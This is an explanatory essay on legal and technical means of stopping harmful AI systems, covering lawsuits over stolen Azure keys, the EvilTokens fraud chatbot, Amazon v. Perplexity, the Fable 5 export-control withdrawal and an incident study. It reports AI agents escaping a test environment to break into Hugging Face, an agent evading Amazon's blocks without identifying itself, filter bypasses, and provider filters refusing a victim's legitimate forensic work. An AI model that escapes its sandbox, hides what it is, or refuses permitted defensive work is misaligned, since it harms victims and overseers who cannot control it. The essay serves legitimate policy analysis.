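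Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) describes a program called de3u, which gave users a simple form for requesting images. The program sent each request to a proxy server, which forwarded it to Microsoft's computers with a stolen key. The proxy saved the finished image on a rented Amazon server in Virginia and sent the result back to the user. De3u also showed users when Microsoft's filter had rejected a request, so they could work out which words would get through.

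Microsoft sued ten Doe defendants in a federal court in Virginia on 19 December 2024. It made its usual computer fraud, racketeering, trademark and trespass claims. It also accused the defendants of interfering with its customers' contracts by using up credit the customers had paid for.

The most useful addition was a claim under a different part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act from the one behind Microsoft's takedown notices. This part bans bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works or supplying tools to do so. Microsoft argued that its cloud software was the copyrighted work and its key system was the lock. The law allows damages of $200 to $2,500 per act, and Microsoft alleged at least 2,500 acts, which comes to between $500,000 and $6.25 million.

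The trademark claim is harder to accept, because Microsoft's service had made the images. The service attaches a hidden label to each image that names Microsoft as the source, and Microsoft argued that this would wrongly associate it with the images.

The defendants lived in several countries, so Microsoft had to explain why a Virginia court could hear the case. It cited the Amazon server and the group's use of .org and .net addresses, whose registries are in Reston, Virginia. It added that, if these links were too weak, the court could consider the defendants' dealings with the United States as a whole. The same argument could work against the foreign operator of an AI agent that uses an American model or cloud service.

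The court granted a restraining order and then a preliminary injunction. Microsoft seized aitism.net, which teiss' *Microsoft sues cybercriminals for breaching Azure OpenAI platform* describes as a central hub for the operation. According to a spokesperson cited in CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme*, the company would redirect the domain's traffic to its sinkhole and study it. Microsoft had also obtained permission to demand records early and to preserve evidence at the places hosting the group's infrastructure.

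In the amended complaint, Microsoft spelled the domain aitism.net in some places and atism.net in others, including the passage asking the court to secure it. An order with the wrong spelling could take down a stranger's website, and no defendant was in court to notice the error. There is no sign that the inconsistency caused any harm.

### Four names and no reported arrests

When the court unsealed the case in January 2025, members of the group began to accuse one another. Someone on a discussion board Microsoft was watching posted a link to a LinkedIn profile and said it belonged to "Fiz", one of the developers. On 11 January somebody emailed Microsoft's lawyer to say a user called "drago" was selling access to Azure. Others posted the lawyers' names, contact details and photographs.

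On 27 February Microsoft named four people: Arian Yadegarnia in Iran, Alan Krysiak in the United Kingdom, Ricky Yuen in Hong Kong and Phát Phùng Tấn in Vietnam. It said it had identified them from its investigation and from records it had obtained through the court, and did not say how much the gossip had helped. Tips from criminals trying to blame one another are weak evidence on their own, but investigators can use them to decide whose records to request.

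Microsoft had also identified people in Illinois and Florida but kept their names secret to protect possible criminal investigations. It dropped its civil claims against the person in Illinois for the same reason. The remaining Doe defendants were mostly users of the service, and Microsoft believed three of them lived in Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark.

Microsoft said it was preparing to refer the case to prosecutors in the United States and abroad. In mid-2026 its public case list still showed no arrest or judgment in the case. The list does include arrests in Nigeria over RaccoonO365, a phishing service, and prison sentences of two to three years in Egypt over another, Fake ONNX. Nigerian and Egyptian authorities were evidently willing to pursue suspects in their own countries, but Iran is much less likely to do so for an American company.

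About three months before it sued, Microsoft cancelled and replaced the stolen keys, which stopped their use. Through the lawsuit, it seized a website and identified people involved. The lawsuit did not shut down an AI model, because the image generator was Microsoft's own product and other customers were using it lawfully.

Seizing the website was still useful because the group did not depend on one provider. Microsoft alleges that Yuen built a version of the proxy for Google's cloud, and that the scheme continued until at least January 2025. Microsoft could cancel only its own customers' keys, but by seizing a domain that the proxy network used, it could interfere with access to several companies' models at once.

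### A ban on using Gemini

In June 2026 a federal judge in New York barred an alleged Chinese group called the Outsider Enterprise from using Google's Gemini model and other AI tools for text-message scams. According to Law360's *Google Gets Judge To Block 'Outsider Enterprise' Phishing*, the judge said Google had shown that the group's schemes had "threatened the security of the internet".

The ban will probably have little direct effect on the group's members if they never come to court. Disobeying an injunction is contempt of court, which can lead to a fine or jail, but an American judge cannot impose either on someone who stays in China and keeps their money there. Google also did not need a judge's permission to close the group's Gemini accounts.

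The ban may be more useful against accounts at other companies. Google could send a copy of the order to another model provider with a list of suspicious accounts. A provider that kept serving those accounts might be knowingly acting with the defendants, and the injunction would then bind it too. Most providers would probably close the accounts anyway, but they could point to the order if a customer complained. A provider that did not know the group was among its customers would not be breaking the order.

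A ban also makes the next request to the court easier. If the Outsider Enterprise returned with new websites or accounts, Google could ask for a supplementary injunction without having to persuade a judge from the beginning that the group was dangerous. Cahill asked for a supplementary injunction for Microsoft in the Storm-1152 case.

The judge's ban applies to people, but in practice it can stop only the accounts that a provider manages to connect with them. Making that connection is difficult if they use false names, as Fox Tempest did. The ban would not stop the group if it ran an open-weight model on its own computers.

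### EvilTokens and the arrests in London

EvilTokens, which opened in February 2026, helped criminals break into business email accounts and decide how to make money from them. It charged $1,500 to join and $500 a month. Microsoft linked it to more than 12,000 compromised inboxes at more than 10,000 organisations, according to *Microsoft and partners disrupt EvilTokens, a comprehensive cybercrime service for financial fraud* (Kapko, 2026).

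One of EvilTokens' main methods exploited how people sign in on devices without a proper keyboard, such as televisions. The device shows a short code, and the user types it into a browser on a phone or computer. An EvilTokens customer would start a sign-in and send the code to a victim with a plausible excuse. If the victim entered it, the customer gained access to the victim's email without a password, and that access could continue even if the victim changed the password.

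A chatbot then searched the inbox. *Two arrested in UK after Microsoft takedown of ‘Eviltokens’ AI-chatbot for cybercriminals* (Greig, 2026) describes ready-made prompts for finding discussions of bank transfers, unpaid invoices and the best people to impersonate. The chatbot could also suggest a fraud and draft the messages. Work that used to take criminals days or weeks now took minutes. The chatbot's role was fairly close to that of an AI agent, although the customer apparently still chose which suggestions to follow.

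Microsoft told London's Metropolitan Police about the service's administrators in August. It also sued in the United States with Health-ISAC, a non-profit that helps health organisations share security information. Acting on a court order on 15 September, Microsoft and its partners seized 50 websites and disabled more than 175 supporting domains. Three days later British police searched two addresses in the London area, arrested two men, aged 32 and 38, and took their devices. Police suspected them of money laundering and of making articles for use in fraud, and later released them on bail.

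The American order gave British police no power to arrest anyone. They used their own warrants, which they could do because both suspects lived in London. The websites went down three days before the arrests, which is a little surprising because police in the VenomRAT case arrested the main suspect first. Unless police were watching the two men, the suspects had those three days to destroy evidence.

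On 22 September the court filings were still sealed. Microsoft said they referred to five more unidentified people, who had allegedly worked for the service or used it. About 1,000 criminals had been customers, and most of them presumably remained free. The customers' joining fees alone would have totaled $1.5 million at full price, but the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase traced only about $1.1 million in revenue. Coinbase's count ended in June, so it probably missed substantial revenue.

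Of the three cases, the EvilTokens takedown came closest to stopping a running AI system, because customers lost the websites that provided the chatbot. The models behind the chatbot kept running for everyone else. EvilTokens used several models, and Microsoft named OpenAI as a partner in the takedown but would not identify the other AI platforms. If one provider alone had closed EvilTokens' account, the chatbot might have lost only some of its features. Closing the websites would not necessarily have ended criminals' existing access to victims' email, so the companies also had to warn the victims they could find.

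### Amazon v. Perplexity: a tool cannot break in

In all these cases, the plaintiffs could point to people who had knowingly set out to commit fraud or use stolen access. That will be harder if an AI agent chooses its own steps. The most important American ruling on the subject so far came from a commercial dispute that involved no theft.

Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet. Its built-in Assistant can visit a website and complete a task, such as ordering toilet paper from the user's Amazon account. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the Assistant off its site and tried to block it. Perplexity let its users keep using the Assistant there, and the Assistant did not identify itself to Amazon as an AI agent.

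Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar California law. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that the trial court granted Amazon an injunction in March 2026. The court reasoned that Amazon had not authorised Perplexity's access, and that the users' permission made no difference.

At the appeal hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung said the situation could be seen as the user giving Perplexity a key and Perplexity then entering Amazon's computers. Judge John Hinderaker asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?" Reuters reported both remarks in an article carried by Stockopedia.

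On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, cancelled the injunction. The hacking law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer without permission, so only a person or company can break it. The judges wrote that the Assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so they had to decide which person had used it to gain access.

The Supreme Court has defined access, in this setting, as entering a computer system or part of one. Comet runs on the user's computer, and Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. According to SCC Online's (2026) summary of the opinion, the judges concluded that the user, not Perplexity, had entered Amazon's system with the Assistant's help.

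This distinguished the case from *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, an earlier Ninth Circuit decision. The court held Power Ventures liable for using its own computers to collect information from Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop, even though it had the users' permission. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) treats direct contact between the company's servers and the website as the deciding fact.

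The judges also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour. They worried that Amazon's interpretation could make criminals of ordinary people who used an agent to shop. The digital-rights group EFF, which had made a similar argument to the court, called the result correct both legally and technically.

The reasoning on California law is less convincing. That law also covers someone who causes access, as a company arguably does when it supplies a tool and helps it avoid a block. According to *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), the judges treated this much like the federal claim and again concluded that the users were responsible.

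Amazon petitioned the court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling had "degraded website owners’ ability to set the terms" on which AI agents may enter their systems (quoted in MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*). The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

The decision concerns a preliminary injunction, so the case continues in the trial court. The judges said they were deciding only what "access" meant on these facts, and expressly left open whether Perplexity might be liable in tort. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) notes that no other federal appeals court had yet ruled on the question. Courts in Virginia, New York, Georgia and Florida, where Microsoft has filed many of its seizure cases, do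 not have to follow the decision.

### If nobody knows who runs the agent

Suppose a California bank finds an AI agent inside its payroll system. The agent's traffic comes from a rented server, and the bank wants an ex parte order requiring the hosting company to switch the server off. Even under the All Writs Act, the judge can issue that order only as part of a case, so the bank must have a plausible claim against somebody.

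After the Perplexity ruling, the bank cannot just say that the agent broke the law. It can, however, sue the person who rents the server and runs the agent on it, as a Doe defendant if it does not know the name. That server contacts the bank's computers directly, so the facts are closer to *Power Ventures* than to *Perplexity*. The same is true of Storm-2139's proxy. Botnet operators do not personally enter each infected computer either, and courts have never treated this as a defence.

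The ruling could matter more when several people are involved. For example, one company might develop an agent that a customer runs on a laptop to break into the bank. Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, the customer is probably the one who accessed the bank's computers. If the bank wanted to seize the developer's website to stop further attacks, it would have trouble showing that the developer had accessed anything.

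Microsoft's complaint against Storm-2139 shows one way round this. Microsoft sued Yuen, who had allegedly built the proxy for Google's cloud, for racketeering and for supplying tools to get round technical locks. It did not accuse him of accessing its computers. The claim over tools requires that they be made mainly for getting round locks or have little other use, so it would suit a program like de3u much better than a general-purpose agent that some customers misuse.

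A developer that stays involved may also lose the protection of the Perplexity ruling. In comments added to McCarthy's post, law professor Eric Goldman expects courts to examine how much a company does to help its users. He recalls a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster prevailed over RMG, whose software let ticket brokers buy scarce tickets quickly. As Goldman understands the case, the brokers ran the software, but RMG relayed their requests through many addresses to avoid blocks. He warns that nobody yet knows how much help is too much, so results will be inconsistent and defending a case expensive.

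### If the operator never meant to break in

The hacking law covers only intentional access, but an agent might break into a computer to achieve a harmless goal its operator gave it. This happened in 2026 when OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *Cfaa stories*, by Masnick, Cushing and Gellis, reports a general view that OpenAI probably did not violate the law, partly because no person decided to break in.

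They compare this with the Morris worm of 1988, a program that spread from computer to computer and disabled much of the early internet. Robert Morris did not mean to do so much damage, but a court still convicted him because he had written the program to enter other people's computers. The operator of an agent that unexpectedly turns to hacking has not chosen to break into anyone's computer.

The bank in the earlier example cannot tell at first whether it is dealing with a thief or a careless business. A stolen password or a server rented under a false name suggests a thief, though a capable agent might have stolen the password without being told to. An operator who rented the server openly and paid with a company card is more likely to be careless. If the bank requests an ex parte order, it should be honest with the judge and present the evidence for both possibilities.

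A warning would help settle the matter. An operator who keeps an agent running after learning that it has broken in can hardly call the next intrusion an accident. A careless business would probably stop the agent once warned, but a thief would use the warning to move to another server. It makes sense to warn an operator who can be identified and seems lawful, and to ask a court for a secret order when the operator is hiding.

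Masnick and colleagues also quote TechCrunch's suggestion that American prosecutors might be more eager to bring charges if a Chinese company's agents had done the same thing. That may be true, but prosecutors would still have to prove that someone at the company intended the access.

### Claims that remain

Contract claims are the simplest alternative, because a person can break a contract without meaning to. The Ninth Circuit noted that Amazon could still control access through its terms of service for users. A model provider or hosting company could likewise sue a customer whose agent broke its rules, as Microsoft did with Fox Tempest. The bank could not bring such a claim, because it has no contract with the intruder. Goldman sees a danger in relying too heavily on contracts, because if websites forbid more and more in their terms, ordinary people could face serious legal trouble for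 visiting a site in a way they did not know it prohibited.

Trespass to chattels requires no contract and no proof that a particular person "accessed" a computer in the sense of the hacking law. It requires intentional interference with someone's property, so a careless operator might escape this claim too. But a judge might accept that the operator meant the agent to use other people's computers, even if not in the way it did. In California the plaintiff must also show some harm to the computer or to its use, which may be difficult if the agent only copied files.

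Fraud-based racketeering claims are suited to organised groups like those behind Storm-2139 and EvilTokens, but the claims don't help against an operator who made a mistake, because fraud requires intent to deceive. Trademark claims work only if the agent or its operator has misused a brand.

The natural claim against a careless operator is negligence, but it usually leads to compensation after the harm, and courts rarely base emergency orders on it. If the operator is abroad, the bank may do better to send its evidence to the hosting company, which can close the account without deciding what anyone intended.

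## Two stops of 2026: the Fable 5 withdrawal and the Hugging Face intrusion

Companies other than hosting providers can also stop an AI system without a court order. In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew two of its models from every user because of a letter from the US Commerce Department. In July Hugging Face expelled a group of AI agents from its systems without knowing whose they were, and they turned out to belong to OpenAI.

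### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 was for the general public and had filters that diverted cybersecurity requests to a weaker model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defending computer systems.

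On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told US officials that its researchers had bypassed Fable 5's filters. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also contacted the administration. Officials spent hours the next day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and Fable 5's users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

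The order required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic already blocked users in hostile countries, but nationality is harder to check than location. A French engineer in Texas, for example, may share a company account with American colleagues. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its other models remained available.

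### An export control on a conversation

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a licence for a particular export. According to Lawfare, such a letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally needs. Lutnick's letter was apparently the first export control aimed at specific AI models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*).

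Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds Lutnick gave. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the Commerce Department require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick gave this risk as his reason and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobedience.

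Both grounds are shaky. A person who uses Fable 5 over the internet receives its answers but never the model itself. The Commerce Department treated remote access to software as outside export controls in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters think the department lacks that power now. The military intelligence rule is also an odd basis for an order that covered Canadians and Britons.

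Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's most likely reply, that foreign companies can train a copy of a model on its answers, so access gradually gives away the technology. The essay finds this unconvincing because the rule on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States does not cover finished software, even though engineers can sometimes work out a program's source code from it.

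Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order cancelled. The government lifted the controls a week later, so the court may never decide whether they were lawful. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) asks whether the department had skipped a consultation that the 2018 act requires. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the letter imposing the controls had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one.

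Unlike Microsoft in its botnet cases, Lutnick did not need a judge's approval or a bond, and his order had no end date. It stayed in force for 18 days.

### Anthropic's objections and the government's reply

Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the danger. Officials had described only a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic later reported that several less capable models could find the same flaws. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to show how to exploit one flaw, and every model Anthropic tested, including the older Claude Haiku 4.5, could do the same.

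Anthropic warned that applying this standard to everyone would halt essentially all new releases by leading AI companies. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

The administration publicly defended itself largely by pointing to Anthropic's attitude. According to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), White House adviser David Sacks said that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Kessler told the House committee that the government had acted on its own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call.

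Anthropic had an interest in playing down the flaw, but some outsiders agreed with the company. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line". More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. On the public evidence, Anthropic was probably right that the technique added little to what attackers could already do. It is less clear how officials should act when a warning arrives late on a Thursday and the tests needed to assess it take two weeks. A short suspension with a fixed end date would have been easier to defend than an open-ended one.

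### How access returned, and what foreign users learned

On 26 June Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the restrictions on Fable 5 did not change. Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

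Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) lists three commitments that Anthropic made in return: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future models, and to report malicious activity. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but blocks harmless coding requests more often. The Commerce Department can bring the controls back if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments, and Anthropic is not guaranteed a hearing or an appeal.

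American allies received no special treatment. Britain asked for an exemption, and the White House replied that there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). NATO lost its access. The article is inconsistent about whether ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had lost access or was still negotiating for it. Anthropic could not restore access by itself, so the EU had to raise the matter with Washington. A European Commission spokesperson said that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. French leaders called for more support for Mistral, a French AI company.

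These reactions could make foreign agents harder to stop. The United States needs European police to seize servers and European courts to compel hosts to act, and its order had just cut off Europe's defenders along with everyone else. If European customers move to models from other countries, an American order to a model provider will also reach fewer of these agents.

Withdrawing a model may not stop an agent for long, because its operator can switch to another. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised businesses to find any tools that still called the two models and consider rerouting them, which a criminal could also do in minutes. Kimi K2.7, one of the models that found the flaws in Amazon's report, comes from the Chinese company Moonshot, so a letter to Anthropic does not affect it.

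### Hugging Face expels an unknown intruder

The intrusion at Hugging Face lasted from Saturday 11 July to Monday 13 July, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability at the time, and nobody there had told them to attack Hugging Face. According to Perez, about 700 agents took part.

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's monitoring system uses language models to pick out real threats from many routine security alerts, and several signals together revealed the break-in. Staff closed the flaws the intruder had used, rebuilt the affected machines and revoked the stolen credentials. They also changed the alerts so that serious ones reach someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had delayed their response.

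Hugging Face had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events to find out what the agents had done. It first tried commercial AI models, but their filters blocked the work because the filters could not tell an investigator from an attacker. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. Model providers' safeguards can therefore hinder a victim's investigation, at least until the provider approves the victim for security work. OpenAI gave Hugging Face that approval after the attack.

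The analysis did not identify the operator. When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, it knew that an autonomous system was responsible but did not know which model the system used or who ran it. It had reported the attack to the police.

### How OpenAI found out

OpenAI staff found the evidence in their own logs on the weekend of 18 and 19 July, according to Reuters reporting quoted in Security Affairs. They then asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials. Willison's timeline, based on OpenAI's later presentation, says Hugging Face had already revoked them because the intruder had used them. The two companies first spoke on about 20 July, four days after Hugging Face's announcement and a week after the intrusion ended.

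OpenAI (2026) admitted responsibility on 21 July and wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That account may be accurate, but it omits the order of events. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the breach a week after it happened.

Identifying the operator therefore depended on its own records and its willingness to come forward. A criminal abroad would have had no reason to come forward. Tracing the traffic would also have been difficult, because the agents had used other people's accounts on four online services, one of them to relay traffic. An investigator following that traffic back from Hugging Face would first have reached the owner of the relay account, and would then have needed the service's records to go further.

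Hugging Face also could not protect anyone else. OpenAI's agents were still active in OpenAI's test environment on 19 July, six days after the intrusion ended, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). If they had chosen another target that week, that target would have had to detect them itself. Expelling the agents also did not reverse what they had done. They had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

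OpenAI eventually deactivated the experimental model involved and restricted access to it. This was easy because OpenAI was both the model provider and the operator, but it had not known there was anything to stop.

### A provider's reach and a victim's evidence

Anthropic could cut off every user of Fable 5, in any country, within five hours of receiving the letter. No botnet takedown has been as fast or as complete, because investigators first have to find a botnet's servers. But the order was far too broad a way to stop a particular agent. Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people, and officials had not accused any of them of an attack.

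Hugging Face, by contrast, had a detailed record of the attack and could act on it without harming other people's work, but only inside its own systems. Closing the operator's account at the model provider could have stopped the agents beyond those systems without affecting other users. But the provider must first match the attack to an account, and OpenAI took about a week to connect this attack with its own agents.

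### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

Two prominent cases cannot show what usually happens. Perez looked for a pattern in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI harms and near misses run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative. The October 2026 version of the study uses a May 2026 copy of the database, which has 1,480 incidents. Perez used 80 of them to develop the method and had Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex each classify the other 1,400 independently. Removing incidents in which AI was only incidental to the harm left 1,213.

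For each one, the coders recorded what, if anything, stopped the system. A stop had to interrupt the harm. When a security robot ran into a child in a shopping mall, the mall withdrew its robots within days, but Perez does not count this as a stop because the collision was already over.

| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 972 | 80.1% |
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing its product | 76 | 6.3% |
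| A government agency or executive order | 58 | 4.8% |
| A court | 41 | 3.4% |
| A platform or cloud provider | 34 | 2.8% |
| An automatic cut-off inside the system | 32 | 2.6% |

Botnet takedowns rely mainly on courts and infrastructure companies, but together these account for only 75 incidents, or about 6%. Most of the court orders rested on public law, such as constitutional or human rights claims, and only 13 came from private claims like the ones Microsoft brings. The Fable 5 withdrawal would presumably count as a government stop, but none of the categories clearly fits a victim that defends itself, as Hugging Face did.

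In about 80% of incidents, the two AI coders agreed on what, if anything, had stopped the system. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.46, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Together these figures imply that the coders would have agreed in about 63% of incidents by chance, because the answer was so often "nothing". Perez settled the disagreements using rules fixed in advance, and also checked 24 of the harder or more serious cases on which the coders had agreed, changing five. The main finding still looks safe, since resolving the disputed cases the other way would raise the share of incidents in which nothing stopped the system to about 86%.

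Perez also examined 632 incidents in which someone could in principle have stopped the system but no means of doing so was in place. In 506 of them, the missing element was legal authority, not technology. This result is weaker because the coders agreed only about 60% of the time on whether a stop was feasible, and because Perez chose to classify deepfakes and similar content spread through platforms as a legal problem. For AI agents, by contrast, technology was missing in 30 of 35 incidents. But Perez counts self-driving cars and robots as agents, and only six of those 30 incidents involved software agents, which is too few to say much about an agent that breaks into computers.

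The database covers only publicly reported incidents in which something went wrong, and half date from 2024 or later. A company that expels an intruder before any harm occurs may never tell anyone, so the true share of harmful AI systems that somebody stops is probably higher than 20%.

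## What the precedents allow against an AI agent run from abroad

Suppose an operator in a country that will not arrest them runs an AI agent that steals invoice payments. The agent breaks into the email of small companies in Britain, Germany and the United States, working on several hundred mailboxes at once. When a company is about to pay a supplier, the agent sends it false bank details from the supplier's mailbox. The agent is hypothetical, but RedVDS's customers committed much the same fraud, and EvilTokens sold a chatbot that helped with most of the steps.

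Victims have the same evidence wherever the agent runs: the IP addresses used to log in to their mailboxes, the text of the false emails and the bank accounts that received the money. Banks can try to freeze those accounts, and email providers can cancel the stolen logins. Who can stop the agent itself depends on where its model and program run.

### An American model provider

In the first setting, the operator runs the program on a computer at home and buys access to a model from an American company. The provider can close the account under its own terms within minutes of finding it. Finding the account takes longer, because the provider sees the requests to its model but not the emails that reach the victims. OpenAI needed at least four days to trace the Hugging Face intrusion to its own agents, even though it had the logs. Here the model wrote the false emails, so a provider that keeps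 records could search them for the emails' wording.

If the provider wants legal protection, an injured company can sue the operator as a Doe defendant and ask for an ex parte order, citing the All Writs Act as the authority for instructing the provider. Microsoft got its restraining order against Fox Tempest's operators three days after suing, though it had been acting against the group for months. American officials have no equivalent power. Perez finds that no American AI law lets an authority halt a running system. The government used an export control to get Fable 5 withdrawn, and the withdrawal cut off every user.

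Closing the account leaves the operator with the program and the stolen logins. Fox Tempest is the closest precedent because its members kept opening new accounts under false names. This operator could do the same or connect the program to a different model.

### Rented servers in a cooperating state

If the operator downloads an open-weight model and runs both the model and the program on rented servers in the Netherlands, there is no model account to close, and nobody can recall the downloaded file. But the hosting company can switch off the servers, and a law-abiding company may do so within hours of a well-documented complaint.

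If the company refuses, forcing it to act requires authority under Dutch law. American prosecutors can request mutual legal assistance, which often takes months. German prosecutors can get the customer's records directly from the host within days, but cannot use the same order to turn off the server. Police forces that have prepared together can act much faster once they are ready, as they did against Emotet, but that operation took up to two years to prepare.

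RedVDS, which also rented from ordinary hosting companies, is the closest case. Microsoft got most of RedVDS's machines shut down within a week, mainly through copyright notices about pirated Windows. An agent that uses a free operating system and a freely licensed model would give nobody grounds for such a notice. Even after a shutdown, the operator would still have copies of the model and program and could start them at another host.

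### A bulletproof host

If the operator moves the agent to a host in St Petersburg that ignores complaints, outsiders have to work around the host. An American court can order the .com registry to take away a domain name within days, but this agent hardly needs one because it logs in to mailboxes directly. Networks can discard the server's traffic without a court order, but the operators of the Aisuru and Kimwolf botnets restored service within hours of Lumen's early blocks. Sanctions stop law-abiding companies from serving the host, but Aeza's IP addresses began moving to a new network within three weeks of it being sanctioned.

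The best opportunity to stop such an agent is through equipment outside Russia. Many bulletproof hosts resell servers from lawful data centres, where police can seize them, as Dutch police did in Limburg on the day the FBI took Virtualine's domain. A capable model also needs expensive processors, which a small reseller probably does not have. The operator might keep only the agent's program at the bulletproof host and use a model hosted elsewhere, in which case that model's supplier could cut the agent off.

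If the model and program both run on the host's own machines in Russia, foreign authorities can do little except disrupt the connection and protect the victims. Virtualine is a close precedent for this case too, because it was still hosting the criminal forum's new site on the day it lost its domain.

### Copies on hijacked machines

In the last setting, the agent copies itself to thousands of hijacked computers in dozens of countries. The computers' owners have no contract with the operator to end. An American judge can issue a warrant for remote searches across the United States, and Germany has passed a law that lets its police change dangerous data on other people's systems. Many other countries have no clear rule. Defenders might also cut the copies off from one another through peer-to-peer sinkholing, as CrowdStrike did with the Sality botnet, the closest precedent.

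Most home computers are too weak to run a very capable model, so the copies would probably share a model on a few stronger machines or buy access from a provider. Those machines or accounts would be the best target. If a small model were good enough for invoice fraud, each copy could run its own and keep stealing after defenders had isolated it.

The table compares the four settings. The times are rough estimates based on the earlier cases, and start when investigators know what to target.

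| Where the agent runs | Who can act, and on what ground | Likely time | What survives | Closest case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American model provider | The provider, under its terms or a court order in a Doe lawsuit | Hours under its terms; days with an order | The program, stolen logins and access to other models | Fox Tempest |
| Rented servers in a cooperating state | The host, under its terms; local police, under local law | Hours or days after a complaint; weeks or months after a formal request | Copies of the model and program | RedVDS |
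| Bulletproof host | Registries, by court order; networks, by choice or because of sanctions; police, by seizing equipment in cooperating states | Hours for a block; days for a domain; often months for sanctions or a seizure | Often the server and everything on it | Virtualine |
| Hijacked machines | Police, with a warrant where the law provides one; owners and internet providers, voluntarily | Usually months | Every machine that nobody finds | Sality |

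### Which settings occur now

Criminals already use resold model accounts and open-weight models. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a warning about "agentic offensive frameworks", which are agent programs that security testers developed to try out break-ins and that attackers now use for real ones. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency had seen the rise since September. The agency attributed the attackers' low costs largely to these frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

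An illegal reseller sells access to a model through an account that is not the buyer's, as Storm-2139 did with stolen keys. An attacker who buys this access still depends on a model provider that can cut it off. But the account may belong to a lawful customer, and several criminals may be using it at once. Closing it interrupts all the criminals until the reseller finds another account.

An attacker with an open model depends instead on whoever supplies the server, which may be an ordinary hosting company or a bulletproof one. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, June 2026) argued that freely available models had closed the gap with the leading ones. Even if that overstates it, invoice fraud does not need the best model, so the attacker would lose little by leaving an American provider.

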